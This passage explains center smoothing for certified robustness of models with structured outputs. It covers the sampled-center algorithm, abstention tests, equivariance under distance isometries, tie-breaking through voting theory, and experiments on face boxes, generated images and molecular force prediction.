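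The outputs can be images, sets or graphs, because the proof uses only the symmetry of d and the triangle inequality. Unlike the certificate for the mean, it does not require the base model's outputs to be bounded, so outputs outside the ball can be arbitrarily far away.

Majority voting is the special case of center smoothing where d is 0 for equal class labels and 1 for different ones. A ball with a radius below 1 then contains a single label, so a label with probability p above 1/2 is the center. We can take R = 0 as long as p > Φ(ε/σ), or equivalently ε < σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certificate for majority voting.

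For outputs that vary continuously, the bound does not shrink to zero with ε. Suppose the outputs at x follow a standard normal distribution. The center is 0, and a ball around it needs a radius of 0.67 to hold half the distribution, so the bound is at least 1.35 even for a tiny perturbation. For ε = σ/2, R is 1.02 and the bound is 2.04, while the median's certificate gives 0.5. The median is therefore the better choice when the output is a single number. Center smoothing is useful when the elementwise median does not respect the outputs' distance or symmetry.

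### Choosing a center from samples

Finding the smallest ball that contains half of a set of points is NP-complete for general distances. Kumar and Goldstein therefore consider only sampled outputs as centers. Their algorithm runs the base model on n noisy copies of the input, computes the distance between each pair of outputs, and returns the output with the smallest median distance to all the outputs.

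Choosing the center from among the samples at most doubles the radius. Let r be the radius of the smallest ball that holds half of the samples. Any two samples in this ball are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any one of them contains the rest. The sample with the smallest median distance to all the samples therefore has a median distance of at most 2r.

The two-of-three example from the previous section shows that the factor of two can occur. The outputs are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with equal probability, and d counts the entries that differ. A ball of radius 1 around (1, 1, 1) contains all three. But the outputs are at distance 2 from each other, so a ball around one of them needs a radius of 2 to hold half of the distribution. The benefit of centering the ball on a sampled output is that the prediction is always one the base model produced. Here it has exactly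 two entries equal to 1, as required. Similarly, a sampled table of forces adds up to zero if the base model's forces always do.

The drawback is that a sampled output keeps its noise. Suppose the output is an image of 3,072 numbers, each with independent normal noise. Nearly all noisy outputs lie at about the same distance from the noise-free image, and even the closest of 10,000 is only about 5% closer than a typical one. Averaging the outputs would remove most of this noise.

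With 10,000 samples, the algorithm computes 50 million pairwise distances and keeps all the outputs in memory. For large outputs such as images, Kumar and Goldstein instead draw about 30 candidates and compare each with a separate sample, which they process in batches. If that sample has 10,000 outputs, this takes 300,000 distances. Each candidate has at least an even chance of falling in the smallest ball that holds half of the distribution, so the probability that all 30 miss it is less than one in a billion.

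### The abstention test and the quantile

The chosen center may be poor by bad luck, so the algorithm tests it on n fresh outputs. Let r now be the center's median distance in the first batch, and let ρ be the share of fresh outputs within distance r of it. The algorithm abstains, meaning that it returns no prediction, unless

ρ − Δ₁ ≥ 1/2 − Δ, where Δ₁ = √(ln(2/α₁)/(2n)).

Here Δ is a safety margin, usually 0.05, α₁ is the permitted probability of failure, and Δ₁ allows for sampling error. With n = 10,000 and α₁ = 0.005, Δ₁ is about 0.017, so the algorithm abstains if fewer than 46.7% of the fresh outputs fall into the ball. About half should, so it rarely abstains when one ball clearly fits best. The algorithm also requires Δ₁ to be at most Δ, which takes at least 1,199 samples.

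To certify the prediction, the algorithm draws another m outputs and measures their distances from the center. It needs a radius R̂ for which the ball around the center holds more than 1/2 + Δ of the outputs at every x′ within ε of x. By the Gaussian bound, it is enough if at x the ball holds more than

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/2 + Δ) + ε/σ).

The algorithm takes R̂ to be a quantile of the measured distances, at the slightly higher level

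q = p + √(ln(1/α₂)/(2m)),

where α₂ is the permitted probability of failure for this step. The extra term comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the share of samples below any threshold can exceed the true probability.

Let Δ = 0.05, α₂ = 0.005 and m = 10,000. Then Φ⁻¹(0.55) ≈ 0.126, and the extra term is √(5.30/20,000) ≈ 0.016. At ε = σ, p = Φ(1.126) ≈ 0.870 and q ≈ 0.886, so R̂ is roughly the 89th percentile of the sampled distances. The quantiles for other perturbations are as follows.

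| ε | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.566 |
| 0.5σ | 0.734 | 0.750 |
| σ | 0.870 | 0.886 |
| 1.5σ | 0.948 | 0.964 |
| 2σ | 0.983 | 0.9995 |

Certification stops when q reaches 1, at ε ≈ 2.01σ. Just below this limit, R̂ is among the largest few of the 10,000 distances, so a few outlying outputs can make the bound too large to be useful. Using a million samples raises the limit only to about 2.8σ.

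The final certificate is 3R̂ rather than 2R̂ because the algorithm uses a sampled center. Consider the prediction at x′, and let r̂ be the smallest radius with which any ball holds at least 1/2 + Δ of the outputs there. If the algorithm does not abstain, then with high probability a ball of radius 2r̂ around its prediction holds at least 1/2 − Δ of the outputs. The ball of radius R̂ around the prediction at x holds more than 1/2 + Δ of them, so the two balls overlap. It also follows that r̂ ≤ R̂, which gives

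R̂ + 2r̂ ≤ 3R̂.

For Euclidean distance, there are algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the smallest ball, so the factor can be brought close to 2.

A vote over complete labelings gave no certificate for the earlier image with 10,000 pixels, each of which keeps its usual label on 99.9% of the noisy copies. A noisy copy of this image has about ten unusual labels, and the sampled center typically has one or none. At ε = σ, R̂ is therefore about 15 pixels, which guarantees that at most 45 of the 10,000 labels change.

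Kumar and Goldstein point out that center smoothing gives a single certificate for the whole labeling, which avoids the uncertainty that accumulates when each pixel is certified separately. The certificate limits how many labels can change but not which ones, so all 45 could belong to the same pedestrian.

### The distance determines the symmetry

An isometry g of d maps the ball of radius r around y onto the ball of radius r around g•y, so the transformed distribution g•ν gives the second ball the same probability that ν gives the first. The smallest ball that holds half of the distribution therefore moves with g, and so does its center. This is Proposition 7 of Schuchardt and colleagues, which assumes that the center is unique or that ties are broken in a way that respects the symmetry. They also show that the argument works for sampled outputs. An isometry preserves all pairwise distances,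 so the same sample still has the least median distance.

Choosing the output distance therefore chooses the symmetries that the scheme is sure to preserve.

Under Euclidean distance, rotations, reflections, translations and permutations of the coordinates are all isometries. If we rotate the three points from the start of this section by 45°, the center rotates with them, from (0.5, 0) to (0.35, 0.35).

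Center smoothing does not generally commute with stretching one coordinate. If we triple the first coordinate, the points become (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2). Now the first and third are closest, so the center is (0, 1), whereas tripling the first coordinate of the old center gives (1.5, 0). The mean and the elementwise median both commute with this stretch. Multiplying all coordinates by the same factor rescales every distance equally, so changing the units of all forces causes no problem for center smoothing.

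The **Jaccard distance** between two regions of an image is one minus the ratio of the area of their intersection to the area of their union. Any invertible transformation that multiplies all areas by the same factor preserves it. These transformations include stretches and shears, so the Jaccard distance has more symmetries in the plane than the Euclidean distance.

The noise family and the base model must also share these symmetries. Adding independent noise to each pixel commutes with quarter turns and reflections of a square image, but not with stretching. If the detector finds no box, Kumar and Goldstein set the overlap to zero, which treats an image and its mirror image alike. Median smoothing gives missing boxes the value ∞, which does not treat the two images alike.

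The Jaccard distance cannot exceed 1, so the certificate 3R̂ is informative only if R̂ is below 1/3. The distance equals 1 for any two boxes that do not overlap, however close they are.

**Perceptual distance.** Two photographs can look alike although many of their pixels differ. The perceptual distance LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and adds up the weighted squared differences between its activations. Squared differences violate the triangle inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but going by way of 1 costs only 1 + 1. They do satisfy

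d(a, c) ≤ γ(d(a, b) + d(b, c))

with γ = 2. Kumar and Goldstein show that the certificate then becomes γ(1 + 2γ)R̂, or 10R̂. One can do slightly better by taking square roots. The square root of this distance obeys the ordinary triangle inequality and ranks the samples in the same way, so it is at most 3√R̂, and the distance itself is at most 9R̂.

The symmetries of a perceptual distance depend on the network. With an ordinary convolutional network, turning both images by 90° generally changes the distance between them. Center smoothing may then lose equivariance under quarter turns even if the base model and the noise have it. Averaging the distance over the four quarter turns,

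d̄(y, y′) = (1/4) Σ d(g•y, g•y′),

makes every quarter turn an isometry and preserves the relaxed triangle inequality, at four times the cost per distance.

A certificate also does not limit changes that its distance fails to measure. For example, the total variation distance compares the differences between neighboring pixels in two images, so it is zero if one image is a uniformly brighter copy of the other. A certificate for this distance therefore does not limit changes in overall brightness.

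### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method for text generation, chooses its output much as center smoothing chooses a sampled center. It samples several texts from a language model and returns the one that is most similar to the others on average. Jinnai and Ariu (2024) point out in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that this text is the medoid, the sample with the smallest sum of distances to the rest. Center smoothing minimizes the median distance instead of the sum. Both rules commute with isometries because they depend only on pairwise distances.

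In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) convert each sampled text into a structured answer, such as a set or a graph. They then compute the answer with the smallest expected distance directly, so it need not be one of the samples. The best answer varies with the distance. If the distance depends only on whether two answers are identical, the best answer is the most frequent one. If it is the number of elements in which two sets differ, the best answer is the set of elements that appear in a majority of the samples. For directions and the cosine distance, the best answer is the mean, rescaled to length 1.

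The schemes of the previous section fit the same pattern. The squared Euclidean distance gives the mean, and the sum of the absolute coordinate differences gives the elementwise median. A 45° rotation changes the second distance, which is why the elementwise median does not commute with the rotation.

Minimizing an average can produce a compromise that nobody wants. In *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) asked a model to help a customer with a faulty router by writing either repair instructions or an email requesting a replacement. Standard minimum Bayes risk decoding selected an answer that mixed the two. They also built 3,000 collections of texts, each with several clusters, such as questions and statements. The selected text was the best representative of its own cluster in only 36% of cases with one common similarity measure and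 48% with another.

Center smoothing avoids such compromises if one tight cluster holds more than half of the outputs. If 55% of the outputs are close to 0 and 45% are close to 10, the center is close to 0, while the mean is about 4.5. But if the outputs form three equal clusters at 0, 10 and 30, the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs covers the clusters at 0 and 10, and its center is 5.

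A majority cluster also doesn't guarantee a good certificate. With 55% of the outputs at 0, the theoretical bound is small only for ε below 0.13σ. For larger ε, the ball around 0 has to contain more than 55% of the outputs, so it must reach the cluster at 10, and the bound jumps to 20.

The rule that minimizes the mean distance can have a certificate too, though a weaker one. Suppose the ball of radius R around f(x) holds a share p > 1/2 of the outputs at x′, and let D be the distance from f(x) to f(x′). Compared with f(x), the new prediction is at least D − 2R farther from every output in the ball and at most D closer to every other output. It can have the smallest mean distance only if p(D − 2R) ≤ (1 − p)D, which gives

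D ≤ 2pR/(2p − 1).

For p = 0.75 this is 3R, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1/2. Center smoothing guarantees 2R for every p above 1/2.

Neither bound applies directly to the learned similarity scores often used for text, because these scores generally do not satisfy the triangle inequality. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) return to voting. They add noise to the image that accompanies a question, use a second language model to group answers with the same meaning, and output an answer from the largest group. The usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p) then applies, where p is the largest group's share of the answers.

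The second model's mistakes need not invalidate the certificate. Suppose there are two meanings and the second model confuses them at a rate e < 1/2. If the observed share of the winner is q, its true share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). For q = 0.8 and e = 0.1, this is 0.875. The true share is at least q whenever q exceeds 1/2, so ignoring the errors can only make the radius smaller. Unlike center smoothing, this method gives no guarantee when the answers differ slightly in meaning and no group has a majority.

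### Faces, generated images and reconstructions

Kumar and Goldstein tested center smoothing on fifty inputs per setting and reported medians. Besides the certified bound, they measured the smoothing error, the distance between the smoothed prediction and the base model's output on the clean input.

In the first experiment, a pretrained detector drew a box around the face in celebrity photographs. The perturbation sizes ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, and the noise level was either half the perturbation size or equal to it. With the smaller noise level, the certified Jaccard distance stayed below 0.2, so the boxes for the clean and perturbed photographs must overlap in at least 80% of their combined area.

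This experiment used 10,000 samples for the certificate, and ε = 2σ is almost the largest perturbation that this many samples can certify. A bound below 0.2 means that R̂ was below 0.067, so all but about five of the 10,000 noisy boxes overlapped the predicted box by more than 93%. The detector was therefore already very stable under this amount of noise. The certificate covers only one box per image, whereas the median smoothing of Chiang and colleagues handles a list of objects.

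The second experiment used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 numbers into a picture. It applied the noise and the perturbations to these numbers and used LPIPS to measure how much the picture changed. The smoothed pictures looked much like the original ones, but the certified distance grew quickly with the perturbation, partly because of the factor of 10. The perturbations were also small, between 0.01 and 0.05. The paper gives Δ = 0.8 for this experiment, which must be a misprint because Δ cannot exceed 1/2. Rotating a picture does not correspond to any known transformation of the 128 numbers, so equivariance played no role.

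The third set of experiments used networks that compress and restore small images or reconstruct them from 256 measurements. In both cases the smoothing error stayed well below the certified total variation distance.

Center smoothing was also compared with the mean on the same networks, using Euclidean distance. For ε = 2σ, the general bound on how far the mean can move is 19.0 for images of handwritten digits and 37.7 for small color photographs. Center smoothing gave smaller bounds at every perturbation tested. The comparison somewhat favors center smoothing, because it measures how much the outputs vary around the given input, while the bound for the mean uses only the range of possible pixel values.

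For a fixed perturbation, less noise usually gave a better certificate. Less noise requires a higher quantile, but it also brings the outputs closer together. For large outputs, the increased closeness tends to matter more than the higher quantile, because most noisy outputs lie at similar distances from the center. Lowering the noise helps until ε/σ reaches the limit at which certification stops. Training the base models on noisy inputs reduced the smoothing error and the certified distance, although models without such training still gave useful certificates.

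### Forces on molecules

In these experiments the output distance mattered more than the symmetry. Schuchardt and colleagues, however, used center smoothing because of its symmetry when predicting forces for MD17, a collection of simulated configurations of eight small molecules. Before their work, no method could certify rotation-equivariant models.

The output distance is again the average length of the differences between force vectors, and it stays the same if we rotate all the vectors together or reorder the atoms. The noise was isotropic Gaussian, and the base models were equivariant. By Proposition 2, each certificate therefore also covers every rotated, shifted or renumbered copy of the perturbed molecule.

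For each molecule, they trained on 1,000 configurations and tested on another 1,000. They used 10,000 samples each for the prediction, the abstention test and the certificate, with Δ = 0.05 and an overall confidence of 99%. The algorithm never abstained. With the main model, DimeNet++, certifying all 1,000 configurations of a molecule took 10.5 hours, or about 38 seconds each.

The noise had a standard deviation of 1 femtometer (fm) in each coordinate, and the perturbations went up to 2 fm, in line with the limit of about 2σ. In kcal/mol/Å, a common unit of force in chemistry, DimeNet++ had average test errors between 0.19 and 0.74, depending on the molecule. Its average certified bounds were 2 to 13 times smaller. The other two models gave these results:

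| Model | Average test error (kcal/mol/Å) | Average certified bound (kcal/mol/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| SchNet | 0.51 to 1.89 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| SphereNet | 0.45 to 1.4 | 0.35 to 1.61 |

SphereNet is more accurate than SchNet, but its bounds are about ten times larger. They also varied much more between training runs.

These perturbations are extremely small. A bond between carbon and hydrogen is about one ångström (Å), or 100,000 fm, long, and a carbon nucleus is about 5 fm across. The 2 fm is a total for the whole molecule, the square root of the sum of its atoms' squared displacements. If all nine atoms of an ethanol molecule move equally far, each moves by 0.67 fm.

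Thermal motion is thousands of times larger. In equilibrium, a vibration's stiffness times its mean squared amplitude equals k_BT. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) uses this relation to test force models. At room temperature k_BT is about 0.6 kcal/mol, and a carbon–carbon single bond has a stiffness of roughly 600 kcal/mol/Å², so the typical amplitude is √(0.6/600) ≈ 0.03 Å, or 3,000 fm. Softer motions, such as bond twisting, have larger amplitudes.

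No useful certificate of this kind could cover thermal motion, because the true forces change too much. Stretching the bond by 0.03 Å changes the force by almost 20 kcal/mol/Å, far more than any test error. The certified perturbations are closer in size to rounding errors. Rounding ethanol's coordinates to five decimal places in Å typically moves the molecule by about 1.5 fm in total, which the certificate covers. Rounding to three decimal places moves it by about 150 fm.

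The stiffness also helps to interpret the bounds. Moving an atom by 1 fm against such a bond changes the force by 0.006 kcal/mol/Å. In the experiment, every atom moves in all three directions and has one or more bonds, so the true forces on two noisy copies of ethanol should differ by roughly 0.02 kcal/mol/Å on average. Three times this difference is 0.06, and SchNet's average bound for ethanol is 0.04, so SchNet's bounds are about what one would expect from a smooth and physically reasonable model. SphereNet's bounds are much too large for that, which suggests that its forces fluctuate over distances at which the real forces hardly change.

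Schuchardt and colleagues also tried noise levels σ of 10 and 100 fm with DimeNet++. The largest certifiable perturbation grew in proportion to σ, and the average bounds grew roughly in proportion. They suggest that the model is nearly linear over such short distances, which makes the spread of its outputs proportional to the noise. At 100 fm, proportional growth would make the bounds about 8 to 50 times larger than the test errors. None of the models had been trained on noisy configurations.

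The contrast between SchNet and SphereNet fits more recent evidence that test errors are a poor guide to stability. Hänseroth and Dreßler ran fourteen checks on 64 pretrained force models, including one that rotates a cluster of atoms and tests whether the predicted forces rotate with it. Models with similar reported accuracy differed by up to two orders of magnitude in these checks. As one model trained further, its test errors improved but its simulations became worse and finally failed. Hänseroth and Dreßler call the checks certifications, but the checks measure errors on example structures and do not bound the error for every nearby input.

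## Ties, finite samples and abstention

The proof that center smoothing commutes with isometries assumes a unique center, but several centers can tie. Suppose the base model returns the sign of a number, and we smooth it with Gaussian noise at x = 0. The outputs −1 and 1 each have probability 1/2, so a ball of radius 0 around either value holds half of the distribution, and the two values are tied centers.

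The base model and the noise are equivariant under reflection, which turns x into −x and an output y into −y. Reflection leaves the input 0 unchanged, so an equivariant predictor must satisfy f(0) = −f(0), and so f(0) = 0. Center smoothing cannot return 0, because a ball around 0 contains none of the output distribution until its radius reaches 1. Kumar and Goldstein let the method return any of the tied centers, and either choice breaks equivariance.

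The mean is 0, and so is the median if we take the midpoint of all possible medians. But the symmetric answer can be a bad one. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, discuss a physical system whose energy at position y is y⁴ − 2y² + 1. The energy is lowest at −1 and 1, but an equivariant network that must predict a single lowest-energy position returns 0, where the energy has a local maximum.

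Some ties can be broken in a way that preserves equivariance. Let the base model be h(z) = Φ(z/σ), so reflecting the input from z to −z changes the output from y to 1 − y. At x = 0, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ spreads the outputs uniformly between 0 and 1. A ball of radius 0.25 around any point from 0.25 to 0.75 contains half of them, so all these points are tied centers. Choosing the midpoint of the tied centers returns 0.5 and preserves the symmetry, while always choosing the smallest returns 0.25 and breaks it.

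### The stabilizer criterion

To tell the two kinds of tie apart, take a class of output distributions that is closed under the group, meaning that it contains every transformed copy of its members. For each distribution ν in the class, let A(ν) be the set of allowed outputs, such as the tied centers or the most frequent classes. This set has to transform with the distribution, so A(g•ν) = g•A(ν). If we ignore continuity and measurability, an equivariant scheme that returns only allowed outputs exists exactly when every ν in the class meets the following condition:

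some y in A(ν) satisfies s•y = y for every s in the stabilizer of ν.

The condition is necessary because s•ν = ν implies ξ(ν) = ξ(s•ν) = s•ξ(ν), so the scheme's own prediction must be such a y.

To see that it is sufficient, we can construct a scheme:

1. Group the distributions into orbits, where an orbit consists of all transformed copies of one distribution. From each orbit, pick one distribution ν₀ and an allowed output y₀ that the stabilizer of ν₀ leaves unchanged.
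2. Define ξ(g•ν₀) = g•y₀ for every g.
3. This definition is consistent. If g•ν₀ = k•ν₀, then k⁻¹g is in the stabilizer of ν₀, so k⁻¹g•y₀ = y₀ and therefore g•y₀ = k•y₀.
4. The scheme is equivariant because ξ(k•(g•ν₀)) = (kg)•y₀ = k•ξ(g•ν₀). Its predictions are allowed because g•y₀ lies in g•A(ν₀) = A(g•ν₀).

Xie and Smidt prove the corresponding statement for functions on a single orbit, and the construction above repeats theirs for every orbit.

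In both examples, the stabilizer consists of the identity and the reflection. For the outputs −1 and 1, the reflection fixes only 0, which isn't a tied center, but for the evenly spread outputs it fixes 0.5, which is a tied center.

If the outputs are vectors and the group acts by affine maps, the stabilizer fixes the mean, provided the mean exists. The criterion can then fail only if the mean isn't an allowed output. This happens with discrete outputs. In the earlier example, exactly two of three entries had to be on, so no valid output stays the same under all reorderings.

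The construction treats each orbit separately, so two very similar distributions may get very different predictions. Also requiring continuity creates further obstructions, for example for angles.

### Symmetric inputs

Equivariant networks have the same limitation even without smoothing. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, show that the output of an equivariant function has at least the symmetries of its input, a principle they trace to Pierre Curie. For example, a network that is equivariant under quarter turns cannot turn a picture of a round 0 into a picture of a 1, because a quarter turn changes the 1 but leaves the 0 the same. An equivariant predictor also has to give the same label to all 99 outer nodes of the star graph discussed earlier, because they are interchangeable.

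A smoothing scheme is even more restricted because it depends only on the output distribution. Suppose the input is a pair (a, b), the base model returns the sign of a, and a half turn changes the signs of a, b and the output. The half turn maps (0, 1) to (0, −1). These are different inputs, so an equivariant function could return 1 for (0, 1) and −1 for (0, −1). But both inputs have the same output distribution, with probability 1/2 each on −1 and 1, so every smoothing scheme gives them the same prediction. A tie-breaking rule that also uses the input can solve this problem, in this case by returning the sign of b.

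Kaba and Ravanbakhsh prove that if a finite group acts linearly on vectors and only its identity leaves every vector unchanged, the set of vectors with any symmetry has zero volume. They argue that symmetric inputs still matter, in part because the result doesn't apply to discrete inputs such as graphs, and because real data may favor symmetric inputs, as often happens in physics.

### Noisy copies as voters

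Voting theory contains a well-known case of the criterion. A voting rule is anonymous if it doesn't matter who cast which ballot, and neutral if renaming the candidates renames the winner in the same way. In a smoothed classifier, the noisy copies are the voters and the classes are the candidates.

In *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, Xia (2022) proves that no anonymous and neutral rule can always select a single winner, even with two voters and two candidates. Suppose the voters disagree and the rule selects candidate 1. If we swap the candidates' names, neutrality makes candidate 2 the winner. But the swap only exchanges the two ballots, so by anonymity the winner is still candidate 1.

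*Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) cites a 1983 theorem by Hervé Moulin about elections in which every voter ranks all the candidates. The theorem concerns rules that always elect a single winner and never elect a candidate whom all voters rank below the same other candidate. An anonymous and neutral rule of this kind exists exactly when the number of voters has no prime factor less than or equal to the number of candidates.

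If no prime up to the number of candidates divides the number of voters, the stabilizer contains only the identity, so every output satisfies the criterion. To see why, suppose some renaming of the candidates other than the identity leaves the collection of ballots unchanged. Repeating it a suitable number of times gives a renaming that returns to the start after p steps, where p is a prime no larger than the number of candidates. This renaming also leaves the collection unchanged, but it changes every complete ranking. The ballots therefore fall into groups of p, and p divides the number of voters.

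Without the condition on unanimously beaten candidates, an anonymous and neutral rule may exist but be unattractive. Xia gives Moulin's condition for this case, which permits such a rule for 10,000 voters and three candidates. But suppose half of the voters rank the candidates 1, 2, 3 and the other half rank them 2, 1, 3. Swapping candidates 1 and 2 leaves the collection of ballots unchanged, so the rule has to elect a candidate that the swap doesn't move. The only such candidate is 3, whom everyone ranks last.

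This suggests a practical way to break ties in a smoothed classifier. An odd number of noisy copies prevents ties between two classes, but with three classes and 10,001 copies the counts can still be 5,000, 5,000 and 1. Swapping the two leading classes doesn't change these counts, so no symmetric rule can choose between them from the counts alone. But most classifiers score every class, which gives a complete ranking for each copy as long as no two scores are equal. Since 10,001 = 73 × 137, Moulin's condition holds for up to 72 classes, so a symmetric rule can always use these rankings to choose between the leaders.

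Bubboloni and Gori also describe two common ways to break ties. One uses a fixed list of candidates, as software does when it returns the first of several tied classes, and isn't neutral. The other lets one designated voter decide, so it isn't anonymous. Losing anonymity does little harm in smoothing, where the first noisy copy whose output is among the tied classes can decide. The result then depends on the order of the samples, which is random anyway, but it still commutes with renaming the classes.

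Even if some ties have no symmetric choice, a tie-breaking rule can preserve symmetry for the others. Xia proves that, for elections with ranked lists or committees, some tie-breaking rule preserves anonymity and neutrality on every collection of ballots where any rule could. The same strategy works for center smoothing, where the rule picks a tied center that the stabilizer fixes if there is one and picks arbitrarily otherwise.

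### The guarantee that survives a tie

A useful guarantee holds even if the choice is arbitrary. Neither Kumar and Goldstein nor Schuchardt and colleagues state it, but it follows from their theorems.

Let C(ν) be the set of tied centers of ν. An isometry g maps every ball to a ball with the same radius, so the set is equivariant, C(g•ν) = g•C(ν), even if the rule for choosing one center from it isn't. Assume the noise and the base model are equivariant, and let f(x) be any element of C(ν(x)). Suppose the ball of radius R around f(x) contains more than half of the output distribution's mass at every x′ within distance ε of x.

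1. The prediction f(g•x′) lies in C(ν(g•x′)), which equals g•C(ν(x′)).
2. Undoing the transformation shows that g⁻¹•f(g•x′) lies in C(ν(x′)). It is a tied center at x′, though perhaps a different one from f(x′).
3. The proof of the 2R bound uses only the fact that the prediction at x′ is the center of a smallest ball, so it holds for every tied center. This gives

d(f(x), g⁻¹•f(g•x′)) ≤ 2R.

So f(x) is equivariant-robust with the usual bound, although f isn't equivariant and Proposition 2 doesn't apply.

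For the evenly spread outputs, this bound can't be improved. If f(0) = 0.25, undoing the reflection gives 0.75, which is 0.5 away. For very small ε, R is just above 0.25, so 2R is just above 0.5. For the outputs −1 and 1, the ball around 1 holds more than half of the distribution only when its radius reaches 2, so the bound is 4. This is correct but useless, because the outputs are never more than 2 apart.

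Kaba and Ravanbakhsh propose a different weakening, relaxed equivariance, which requires that f(g•x) = gs•f(x) for some s that leaves x unchanged. They show that an arbitrary choice among the most probable outputs satisfies this condition if the symmetries of x can turn each of those outputs into any other. Reflection swaps −1 and 1, but not the tied centers 0.3 and 0.4 in the other example. Choosing arbitrarily between such centers can therefore violate even relaxed equivariance, although the 2R bound still holds.

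A certified majority vote stays above 1/2 throughout its certified radius, so the exact vote has no ties there and commutes with the group action under any tie-breaking rule. In segmentation, this applies to each certified pixel, but the other pixels may still have ties.

### Fresh noise and transformed noise

The discussion so far concerns exact output distributions, but with finite samples, inputs near a tie also cause problems. Take the sign model at x = 0.01σ. A noisy copy is positive with probability 0.504, so the exact center is 1. In a run of 10,000 noisy copies, the number of positive ones has a mean of 5,040 and a standard deviation of 50, so about 21% of runs return −1. If we smooth x and −x with independent noise, then about a third of the time the two predictions are not reflections of each other.

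The predictions are still equivariant in distribution. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) explains the general principle that if a function of an input and random noise is equivariant in the input, so is the distribution of its outputs. For example, center smoothing returns −1 and 1 equally often at x = 0, so the distribution of its outputs is symmetric even though neither output is.

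It follows that g⁻¹•f(g•x′), computed with fresh noise, has the same distribution as a prediction computed at x′, so Kumar and Goldstein's bound of 3R̂ for sampled centers applies to it with the same probability. But each new run can fail separately. Kumar and Goldstein allow a probability of 0.005 for finding a poor center, so about 50 of 10,000 runs on different orientations could fail.

A vote needs a small safety margin because the winner's probability may be barely above 1/2 at the edge of the certified radius, and a fresh run would then often return another class. By Hoeffding's inequality, a class with probability of at least 1/2 + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) receives more than half of n votes with probability at least 1 − α. For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, this threshold is 0.519. Subtracting Φ⁻¹(0.519)σ ≈ 0.047σ from the certified radius keeps the winner's probability at or above the threshold.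 For p = 0.9, the radius falls from 1.28σ to 1.23σ.

Exact agreement requires transforming the noise as well. If z is a noisy copy of x, we use g•z as the noisy copy of g•x. An equivariant base model then returns g•h(z), so every sampled output transforms by g. Schuchardt and colleagues show that the sampled versions of the vote, mean, median and center then preserve the same symmetries as the exact versions. If two sampled centers tie, choosing the first in the list preserves the symmetry because the transformation doesn't change their order, but choosing the one with the smallest first coordinate may not, because the transformation can change which one that is.

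Using the same random seed for x and g•x adds the same noise ε to both inputs. This is generally not enough to make the finite-sample prediction equivariant, because a rotated molecule needs rotated noise and a reordered molecule needs reordered noise. It is enough for translations, since translating x + ε by t gives (x + t) + ε.

*Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes networks with a similar structure. They take an auxiliary variable that represents the input's orientation, and their symmetry holds when the input and this variable transform together. In smoothing, the noise corresponds to the auxiliary variable.

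Transformed noise is useful for testing software because any disagreement larger than rounding error must then come from the base model or the smoothing scheme. In practice, someone who receives two files of the same molecule usually doesn't know which rotation relates them, so they can't transform the noise to match.

For a small group, one can avoid this problem by fixing the noise in advance and including all its transformed versions. With quarter turns, one could draw 2,500 noise images and use each in all four orientations. Turning the input then turns the whole set of 10,000 noisy copies and only changes their order. This has some costs:

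- The four versions of a noise image aren't independent, so a confidence limit has to treat them as a single observation.
- An attacker who knows the fixed noise can search for inputs on which these particular samples are misleading.
- Rules that break ties by sample order no longer preserve the symmetry.

The stabilizer criterion also applies to such samples. For the sign model at x = 0, noise that comes in pairs ε and −ε always produces an exact tie.

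### Abstention

Abstaining is an option at every tie, because "no prediction", counted as an additional output that no transformation changes, satisfies the stabilizer criterion for every distribution. A scheme can therefore make an equivariant prediction where one exists and abstain elsewhere. But the smoothed predictor is equivariant only if it abstains on g•x exactly when it abstains on x. In segmentation, where a model can abstain at individual pixels, the pixels where it abstains must move with the image.

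Kumar and Goldstein's abstention test meets this condition for isometries if one transforms the noise, since it only counts how many fresh outputs lie within a certain distance of the center. With fresh noise, x and g•x have the same probability of abstention, but a run on one may abstain while a run on the other doesn't. The test also fails to detect ties. In the sign example, about half of the fresh outputs equal the chosen center, which is enough to pass.

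An abstention test that uses individual coordinates can break equivariance. Suppose a predictor abstains when the horizontal coordinates of its outputs have a standard deviation above 1. It abstains if the standard deviation is 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, but makes a prediction if the same outputs are rotated by 90 degrees, even though they are just as scattered. A test that uses the distances between outputs avoids this problem.

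Another test is to abstain if the certified bound is too large. This would catch the tie between −1 and 1, but an arbitrary choice among tied centers can affect the result. For the evenly spread outputs and ε = σ/2, the ball must hold 69% of the distribution, which requires a radius of 0.35 around 0.5 but 0.44 around 0.25. A predictor that abstains whenever R exceeds 0.4 would therefore abstain if it chose 0.25 but not if it chose 0.5. Testing the largest R among all the tied centers removes this dependence.

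Voráček shows that the usual confidence interval for a class probability is wider than necessary, because n votes allow only n + 1 different intervals. Voráček's improved interval also depends on a random number between 0 and 1, so two runs with identical votes can differ on whether to abstain unless they share this number too. Voráček also proposes methods that stop sampling as soon as the votes are conclusive. With transformed noise, the votes for corresponding classes agree after every sample, so both runs stop after the same number of samples.

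A certificate for the exact vote doesn't prevent an attacker from making the sampled predictor abstain. Suppose the predictor abstains unless a 99.9% lower confidence limit for the winner's probability exceeds 1/2, where the limit again comes from Hoeffding's inequality with 10,000 votes. The winner then needs a true probability of about 0.537 at the perturbed input to pass with 99.9% probability. Reducing the certified radius by 0.093σ ensures that true probability at every perturbed input within the smaller radius and at all its transformed copies, so each fresh run on any one of these inputs passes with 99.9% probability.

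## Angles, rotations and other curved output spaces

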